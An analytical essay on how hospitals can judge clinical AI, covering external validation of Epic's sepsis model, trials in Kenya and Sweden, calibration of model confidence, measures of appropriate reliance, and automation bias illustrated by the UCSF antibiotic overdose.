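External validation means testing a system on patients from places or periods other than those its makers used to build it. The standard example, now a historical one, is the sepsis score that Epic supplied with its record software, which many American hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the score with little independent evidence that it worked. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

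The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would produce 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

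Part of the explanation seems to be that the model relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders go into the record that the model uses. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The area under the curve was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

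Epic revised the model in 2022. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 Michigan figures therefore don't measure how the current version performs, and a hospital considering it should ask for results from its own wards.

Checking a product that writes prose is harder still, because someone has to compare each text with the patient's record. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is false or misleading output.

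In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, called these figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It signed a five-year agreement, which it says was not a financial settlement. The agreement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye.

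The agreement did not establish the true rate of severe errors, and a rate as low as the advertised one is very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one summary in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If they checked 3,000 and found none, they could claim only that the rate was below about one in 1,000. At the advertised rate, the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces said it had generated would contain fewer than 54 severe errors, which many hospitals would accept. But a hospital can't judge the claim without knowing what counts as severe and who looked for the errors.

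### Trials that follow the patients

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who train for about four years, see most of the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the notes as the clinical officer types them. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red pop-up appears for serious problems. The officer has to acknowledge the pop-up but can then ignore it.

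*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain that difference, and about 60% of patients never responded.

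The physicians rated notes, and AI Consult is partly a tool for improving notes. If a red pop-up makes a clinical officer write down a temperature she has already taken, her notes improve without any change in the patient's care. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, which could simply reflect better notes, although wrong prescriptions also became less common. Physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

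Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran the randomised trial that Ranji cited against the JAMA article. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in 2025 and published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts again preferred the AI group's notes, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients in that group and 2.0% of the others.

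After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The AI group had slightly more failures, 102 against 94, and the decrease appears only after the adjustment. The adjustment was sensible because the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics, but a reader of the news story would be unlikely to know about it.

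Given the trial's results, a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

The trial also shows that clinicians may rely little on good advice. Experts reviewed the advice attached to 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinical officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Most of these unjustified decisions presumably reflect under-reliance, which would limit the benefit to patients even if the advice were perfect.

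AI for breast screening has some of the strongest evidence of any clinical AI tool. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI was used to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists and to help them find cancers. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that early results showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading for radiologists with AI. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some of those cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a mammogram that was judged normal, are a better measure of what screening misses.

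*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than standard screening, and narrowly did so. They didn't show that it prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, nevertheless presented the result as a 12% reduction, according to Femtech Insider, and Kohli did much the same.

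Sensitivity rose significantly with AI, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no loss of specificity. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, followed by about 82 and 93 interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Most of the rise therefore reflects extra cancers found at screening, whether or not they would have caused symptoms before the next round.

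MASAI is still far better evidence than a score on published cases. It studied real women being screened, radiologists read the mammograms, and the researchers followed the women long enough to find out what screening had missed. The results support using this software alongside radiologists in a programme like Sweden's, but not letting AI read mammograms alone, since a radiologist read every one in the trial.

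### Old results and new models

Nearly all of this evidence is about outdated software, and a poor result from an old model doesn't show that the current one fails. MASAI enrolled its last participants in 2022 and reported on interval cancers in 2026. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already surpassed when the results came out, and Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark". In Microsoft's exercise, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the cases and the newer o3 solved 78.6%.

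Trial results can also go out of date. If a hospital buys a product because of a trial and then installs an update, the trial tested a version the hospital no longer runs. MAI-DxO is a small example of a result that didn't fully carry over from one model to another. Its simulated panel of doctors made most of the models tested significantly more accurate. With o3 and o4-mini, costs fell, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

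Clinics also don't necessarily use the strongest model available, so a company's best test score may come from a model that few patients will encounter. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, which it considered more important than the better reasoning of slower models, because clinical officers need advice before they send the patient to the pharmacy. In Boston, AMIE became so slow after 50 conversations that the researchers switched its underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of performance, but the published accuracy figures combine results from both models.

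How far an old result applies to newer models depends on what caused it. If GPT-4o gave bad advice in some of the Kenyan cases, a newer model may well do better. But a newer model won't make treatment failures more common, and so easier to study, or by itself persuade clinical officers to follow good advice they have been ignoring. It could help by catching problems GPT-4o missed, but a new study would be needed to establish that.

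Hospitals can check each update without waiting years for a trial. They can keep a set of their own past cases with known outcomes, including many hard ones, and run each new version on it before switching. They can also run the new version for a while without showing clinicians its advice, as Penda did with AI Consult in its comparison group. These checks can show within weeks whether the advice has become better or worse, but not whether clinicians will follow it or patients will benefit.

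## Working out how much reliance a system has earned

Even when a hospital knows how often a system is right about the hospital's patients, it still has to decide what its doctors should do with each answer. There is usually something to decide only when the doctor and the system disagree. The doctor should then follow whichever is more likely to be right about that type of case, after allowing for how much each kind of mistake would harm the patient.

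### When the doctor and the system disagree

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right and *c* the share the doctor gets right alone, and suppose their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. The system is right and the doctor wrong in *a*(1 − *c*) of all cases. The doctor is right and the system wrong in *c*(1 − *a*). Therefore

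P(system right, given disagreement) = *a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)]

If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, then in 100 cases only the system is right in 18 and only the doctor is right in 8. The system is therefore right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%. Suppose that in a hard subgroup of patients the system's accuracy falls to 70% while the doctor's stays at 80%. Only the system is then right in 14 cases and only the doctor in 24, so the system is right in just 37% of disagreements. A doctor who applied the 69% figure to these patients would keep deferring to the system when she was probably right.

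If the doctor's and the system's errors are independent, the formula always favours whichever is more accurate, however small the difference. She can therefore do better than always following the more accurate of the two only if she can tell which cases she or the system handles badly.

In practice, the system and the doctor seldom make errors independently, because some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are hard for both. Suppose the system is still right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, but both are wrong in 6 cases out of 100 instead of 2. The system alone is then right in 14 cases and the doctor alone in 4, so the system is right in 78% of disagreements. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the more accurate party when the two disagree. They also make agreement less reassuring, since both are wrong in 7% of the cases where they agree, up from 3%.

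The formula did fairly well in an online experiment that Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) describe in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then showed them an AI's rating and let them revise their own. The AI was wrong on five pictures, which the researchers had chosen at random, and so was right on 79%. The dermatologists' first answers were right 64% of the time, so the formula predicts that the AI would be right in 68% of disagreements. It was right in 1,384 of 1,953, or 71%. The difference is probably due to shared errors, because the dermatologists happened to do worse on the five pictures the AI got wrong.

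If a hospital counts who was right each time a clinician and the AI disagreed, it doesn't have to assume independence. In a Singapore study of mammograms, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents. A trainee should therefore defer to this software more readily than a consultant should.

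For unusual patients, radiologists can be right more often than the AI when the two disagree. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* concerns children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. Five or more radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76. A single radiologist would probably be right less often than five who agree. The result was even more one-sided in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, where a radiologist reviewed 546 scans on which the AI and the original report differed and sided with the report on all but two. However, a radiologist judging between software and a colleague may not be neutral, and many of the differences were minor.

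### Rare diseases and unequal costs

Most alarms can be false when a disease is rare, as with the sepsis alert. If 1% of 10,000 patients have a disease, a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is about 8%.

A doctor whose own sensitivity and specificity are 80%, and whose errors are independent of the system's, would dismiss 18 of the 90 true alarms and 792 of the 990 false ones. A patient whose alarm she dismisses therefore has about a 2% chance of being ill. When she suspects the disease and the system raises no alarm, the system is right more than 99% of the time. The system is right in 69% of all their disagreements, but a doctor looking at one alarm can't use that average.

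Whether a 2% or an 8% chance of disease is worth acting on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If *p* is the chance that the patient is ill, acting makes sense when *p* times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of acting needlessly. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the doctor should order the scan whenever the chance of disease is above about 5%. An alarm justifies the scan if she has no opinion of her own, since the chance is then 8%, but not if she has examined the patient and disagreed, which lowers it to 2%. A 2% chance would probably be enough to justify a second look at the image.

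### What twenty correct answers prove

Doctors naturally judge a tool by how it has done for them so far, but 20 correct answers in a row are fairly weak grounds for trust. Mello asks about suing a doctor who missed an AI's error after seeing it get the previous 20 cases right, and the question has force because such a run seems like good evidence. If a system's error rate is *e*, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − *e*)²⁰, which is still 5% when *e* is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the run rules out only error rates above about 14%, and a system with that error rate would average nearly three mistakes in every 20 cases.

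To bring the limit down to 1%, the doctor would need about 300 correct answers in a row. If she learned the true diagnosis in ten cases a month, this would take two and a half years, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the software.

The past cases also have to resemble the next one. If 18 of the 20 were easy, she has seen only two correct answers on hard cases, which is compatible with an error rate of 78% on such cases. One mistake is also weak evidence. A system that errs in 2% of cases has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one error in 20, so a doctor who stops using a tool after its first mistake may be rejecting something more accurate than she is.

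### Checking a system's stated confidence

Some systems give a confidence level with each answer. If those levels were accurate, a doctor could use them instead of the system's average accuracy and could tell when a case was hard for the system. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gives the usual definition: a model is well calibrated if, for any confidence level *p*, a share *p* of the answers it gives at that level are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

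To check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, researchers group its answers by confidence and plot the share that were right in each group as a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25.

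A buyer should ask for both the calibration error and the Brier score. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer, and is right 90% of the time, has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose another model is equally accurate but reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 10% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is slightly worse, at about 0.02, yet a doctor would know exactly which answers to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.001 for the second.

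Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and asked each to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with a calibration error of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate, at 90.4%, but its calibration error was 0.094 because it was overconfident. GPT-4o had the highest calibration error, at 0.127. The subject mattered about as much as the model. Averaged over the six models, the error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone could produce a gap of two or three percentage points, but is very unlikely to produce one of fourteen.

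Boie and colleagues also say that a calibration error of 0.10 implies a confidently wrong answer in at least one decision out of ten, but this doesn't follow. A model that assigns its answers 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time fits that description. One that assigns 60% confidence and is right 50% of the time has the same calibration error, but few people would call its mistakes confident.

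Results were worse for images and for answers written for patients. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that every model tested on questions about medical images was overconfident and that larger versions were no better. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy never exceeded 0.124, and the models presented 88.4% of their most serious errors with high confidence.

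A model's stated confidence may also be a poorer guide to whether its answer is correct than the probability it assigned to that answer while generating it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two. The assigned probability had the better Brier score for every model, though GPT-4o's two scores were almost the same (0.09 and 0.10). Users normally see only the stated confidence, if they see either.

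Newer models have replaced most of these, and they may be better calibrated. Buyers will often struggle to find out, because only a minority of studies report calibration, according to *Large language models in healthcare*, a review from September 2026. Exam questions are also an easy test of confidence, because they supply the relevant facts and always include the right answer. *When Confidence Fails* describes a harder test, which removes clinical information or the correct option to see whether the model's confidence falls.

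### Counting good and bad reliance separately

A hospital also has to find out whether its doctors follow the system in the right cases. How often they accept its advice can't show this, because a doctor who accepts everything scores 100%. Their accuracy when using the system isn't enough either, since they might have been right without it. Accuracy was still the most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

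Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record a person's answer before and after the advice, and set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agreed. They then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance measures correct switches: when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the person change to the AI's answer? Relative self-reliance measures correct refusals: when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the person stand firm? The dermatologists' answers look like this:

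| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Correct refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Over-reliance |

When the doctors disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When it was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%) and switched in the other 14%. These doctors rarely changed their minds, and a doctor who never did would score 100% for refusing bad advice. Because they switched no more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, the counts give no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

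The scoring makes the doctors look a little worse than they were. It counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a small move towards bad advice could turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Küper and colleagues measured how far the doctors' answers moved, they found that the answers moved slightly more towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice.

Adding the two rates together helps show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Anyone who follows advice at a fixed rate, whatever its quality, gets a total of 100%, so only a higher total shows discernment. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, members of the public tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who saw the AI's advice without an explanation switched to its answer in 29.6% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where they were right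 and it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the total is only 101.5%.

Both rates can be calculated only if the first answer is recorded. The dermatologists' final answers matched wrong advice 625 times, but in 543 of those cases they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, to accept or reject advice without answering first. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. We can't tell how many of the same mistakes these clinicians would have made unaided, so the apparent contrast with the dermatologists' stubbornness may not be real.

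Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer, or refuse to, doesn't show how much harm bad reliance does. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the recommendation with the better expected payoff. The payoffs can give a missed melanoma more weight than a needless biopsy.

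The person's shortfall can be split into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In a reanalysis of an experiment that used questions from the US law school admission test, people followed the AI somewhat too often but lost little by it. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would hardly have helped.

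The dermatologists mainly relied on the AI too little. They followed it in 221 of 1,953 disagreements (11%) and were right on 65% of the pictures. They would have been right on 79% if they had always followed the AI. Even if every change they made had been correct, they would have reached only about 68%. This was an online exercise with no patients, so it can't show how dermatologists behave in clinic, but it is more relevant than most of the research, because the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

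### How much evidence each level of autonomy needs

The more a system does before anyone checks it, the more a hospital should know beforehand. The standard can be fairly modest when the system only gives advice, which the doctor reads after forming her own view. The hospital needs test results from patients like its own, broken down by type of case, and a count of who was right when doctor and system disagreed. The system doesn't have to be more accurate than the doctor. If it is right 70% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, it is still right in more than a third of their disagreements, which is enough if the advice only prompts her to look again. But the hospital should also count how often doctors were right to switch to the system's answer and how often they were right to reject it, since even a very accurate system does little good if doctors follow it mainly when it is wrong.

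Action after review is riskier because the system drafts the order or report and a doctor approves it. She may never form a view of her own, and the system's errors reach the patient unless she notices them. The result depends on how many of those errors she catches and how many correct answers she wrongly changes. Measuring the system's accuracy and the doctor's separately doesn't give either number. The hospital needs a study of the two working together at normal speed, on cases that include known errors, with ordinary care as the comparison.

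Before a system acts without review, someone has to show that the reviewer isn't needed. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compares an AI working alone with radiologists who could consult it as they wished. Counted by fracture, the AI was right in 94.1% of cases and the radiologists in 93.4%. Counted by patient, both were right 96.5% of the time. These scores aren't enough to show that a hospital could do without the radiologists, because a fracture that both missed would not appear in them. By fracture, the AI made 68 errors and the radiologists 76, which add up to exactly the 144 cases on which they disagreed. The study therefore contains no case in which both were wrong, probably because it counted agreement as proof of a correct answer. The radiologists also found 37 fractures that the AI missed. Many of these were probably in patients whom the AI had flagged for another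 fracture, but it found nothing in about 18 of the 405 patients with fractures, and acting alone it might have sent them home untreated.

A system that acts alone therefore needs trials, the strongest form of evidence, showing that patients do at least as well as under the care it would replace. It also needs thousands of checked cases, as with the Pieces summaries, to show that its rate of dangerous errors is below a low limit. The system must also hand over cases it can't handle. If it acts only when its confidence is above 99%, the hospital has to check that at least 99% of those answers are right, which takes about 300 answers without a mistake, and repeat the check after every update. This is feasible for a narrow task with quick results, such as adjusting insulin. It is much harder for general diagnosis, where each type of case needs its own 300 answers and the true diagnosis may take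 months to emerge.

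## Automation bias: how clinicians come to accept wrong advice

When a system drafts an order for a clinician to approve, her review protects the patient from the system's errors only if she notices them. In July 2013, several people at UCSF handled a computerised order for about 39 times the right dose of an antibiotic, and none of them stopped it. Wachter built *The Digital Doctor* around this case. The ordering software was not AI, but the staff accepted its output for reasons that apply just as well to AI.

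### How one tablet became 39

*The Error*, a chapter of Wachter's *The Digital Doctor*, describes a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. He had come in for a routine colonoscopy, and that evening he was due a single tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic.

A junior doctor entered the order with a number that was right for a dose in milligrams, but the form was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied the number by the boy's weight and ordered 38½ tablets. The people who looked at the order saw the right number and missed the wrong unit, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). A handwritten order would have named the drug, the number of pills and how often to give them.

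The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) describes how every doctor, pharmacist and nurse involved carried out the order as it appeared in the record. The junior doctor also had reason to pay little attention to the software's alerts, which were a constant nuisance. According to *The Doctor*, another chapter of the book, even giving Tylenol to a feverish child every four hours triggered one. The Hospitalist lists such alert fatigue among the side effects of the rapid switch to electronic records.

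The pharmacy sent the tablets in sealed packets with barcodes. The nurse, who had worked at the hospital for about ten months, thought the number of tablets was strange and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Her supervisor was busy, so she scanned the packets, and the computer confirmed the dose. But a barcode scan only compares the packet with the order, so it can't reveal a mistake in the order.

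The boy swallowed the tablets, which filled half a cup. He later became anxious and confused and felt numb all over, then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived. When Wachter asked the nurse what she had been thinking, she replied, "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", and began to cry, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016).

Each person had some reason to think that somebody else had already checked the dose. Several checks give less protection when each checker relies on the others. Suppose, as an invented example, that three people each catch 90% of bad orders when they work out the dose from scratch. If they miss orders independently, one bad order in 1,000 gets past all three. If each of them relaxes because the other two are checking, and catches only half, one in eight gets through, although the record shows three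 approvals in both cases.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a similar failure. A patient was supposed to get Dilantin, which prevents seizures, but a pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, as the correct entry in the ordering system. Like the UCSF nurse, the patient's nurse saw a warning sign and explained it away. She noticed that the dispensing cabinet's display disagreed with a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, and she believed the display.

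Wachter still said that patients are "far safer with computers than without them", in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), partly because people can read a typed prescription. A computer can prevent many common mistakes and still make it easier for an extraordinary one, such as the overdose, to get through.

### Why people stop checking

In *The Nurse*, also from *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter writes that trust in software can grow so strong that people discount other information, including what they see and hear. The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and an answer on the screen seems to make it unnecessary. Skitka and other psychologists who studied automation in aviation, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, found that people with automated cues seemed less likely to look for other information or to process all of it. A doctor who reads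 "pneumonia, 85%" may not check the patient's ankles for the swelling that would suggest heart failure. People may also look at information that contradicts the computer without taking it in, a problem Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) discuss in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

The order in which doctors get information also affects their judgement, because people tend to anchor on the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Once someone has suggested pneumonia, a hazy patch on an X-ray looks like pneumonia, and the doctor's questions turn to fever and cough. Anchoring could be a particular problem with systems that make suggestions before the doctor has finished taking the history. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from 2026, tested a voice-based system of this kind and reported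 a sign of over-reliance.

An AI's answer can also make a doctor more confident without leading her to look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's output, and gave reasons if they changed their rating or their confidence. Residents who changed a rating sometimes said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Self-reported reasons are weak evidence of what someone was thinking, but it is still worrying that residents became more confident without citing anything new in the image.

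High workload, complex tasks, lack of time and confidence in the system all make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. The systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found the bias in single tasks too, although researchers used to think it mainly affected people doing several things at once, such as pilots watching instruments while flying. These single tasks were typically diagnoses in which the computer's answer was hard to verify. A doctor can check a drug dose against a table in seconds, but to check whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour, she more or less has to repeat the reading the tool was supposed to save her.

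According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks on hand and when they are near the end of a shift. The effect of reliability is partly understandable, because finding each error takes longer when errors are rarer. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes. If a tool is wrong in one case out of 200, a doctor who checks every case spends ten hours for each error she finds. If the tool improves to one error in 1,000, she spends 50 hours.

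Making a tool more accurate may therefore bring less benefit than its makers expect. The share of patients who get a wrong answer is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the doctor misses. In another invented example, a system is wrong in 10% of cases and the doctor misses a fifth of the errors, so 2% of patients are affected. If a better system is wrong in only 2% of cases but she misses four-fifths of the errors, 1.6% are affected. The better system makes a fifth as many errors, but the number of patients affected falls by only a fifth. Lyell and colleagues describe the same tendency, in which more accurate aids produce more automation bias.

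Chatbots may give doctors another reason to stop checking, because they write wrong answers in the same assured prose as right ones. Doctors are used to treating fluency as a sign of knowledge, since a person who talks fluently about a rare disease has usually studied it. But nobody seems to have shown that chatbots' fluency makes doctors accept more errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, calls the concern plausible but says that none of the studies it found had tested it directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, another review from the same year, bases its warning about fluent output on viewpoint and survey papers. An experiment could settle the question fairly easily by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis either in polished paragraphs or as a bare label.

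### Following a wrong answer and missing a silent one

The UCSF overdose was a commission error, because the staff acted on a wrong instruction. Someone can in principle notice a commission error at the time, since there is an order to question or a mark on a scan to examine. An omission error leaves much less to notice. In the example of the cyclist's broken wrist, the record would show only a normal report and that the patient went home.

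Omission errors may also be more tempting than commission errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the tendency to defer to the machine is strongest when it advises that a case is normal. A normal result lets a busy doctor move on, whereas a suspicious one creates work, which gives her a reason to doubt it. Most of the experiments described below are better at measuring commission errors, because the researchers planted a wrong finding or diagnosis and counted how often people adopted it. They may miss much of the problem with screening software, which most often reports that nothing is wrong.

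### Experiments with planted errors

The early evidence came from rule-based software. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on health care, in *Automation bias*. Most studies found that clinicians did better overall with decision support, but the reviewers thought researchers often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. According to PSQH's summary of the review, clinicians gave up their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one between 6% and 11% of the time.

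That range is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 14% of the cases where they could have done so, which was 1.5% of all their judgements. The 14% describes how well doctors resist bad advice, and the 1.5% describes the harm across all patients.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

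Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

The drop of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced may reflect gains from correct suggestions as well as losses from wrong ones. They always had a suggestion, so nobody knows how accurate they would have been without one. If they would have been right on 60% of the mammograms unaided, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Two neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can also lead to the same treatment, so a wrong rating doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

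Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did measure unaided performance. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause, first in two cases without AI and then in six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. A biased model consistently misdiagnoses some group of patients. Healthcare Dive gives the example of a model that does badly because its training data came from a place where doctors often missed heart disease in women.

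The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Bad advice thus did about four times as much harm as ordinary advice did good. If *q* is the share of patients for whom a model is biased, its benefit disappears when

2.9 × (1 − *q*) = 11.3 × *q*

which gives a *q* of about 20%. This is a rough guide, because the 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from 0.5 to 5.2 points, which would put the limit anywhere from 4% to 32%. The average also conceals who pays. A model that is biased for 10% of patients would slightly improve accuracy overall while making it markedly worse for those patients.

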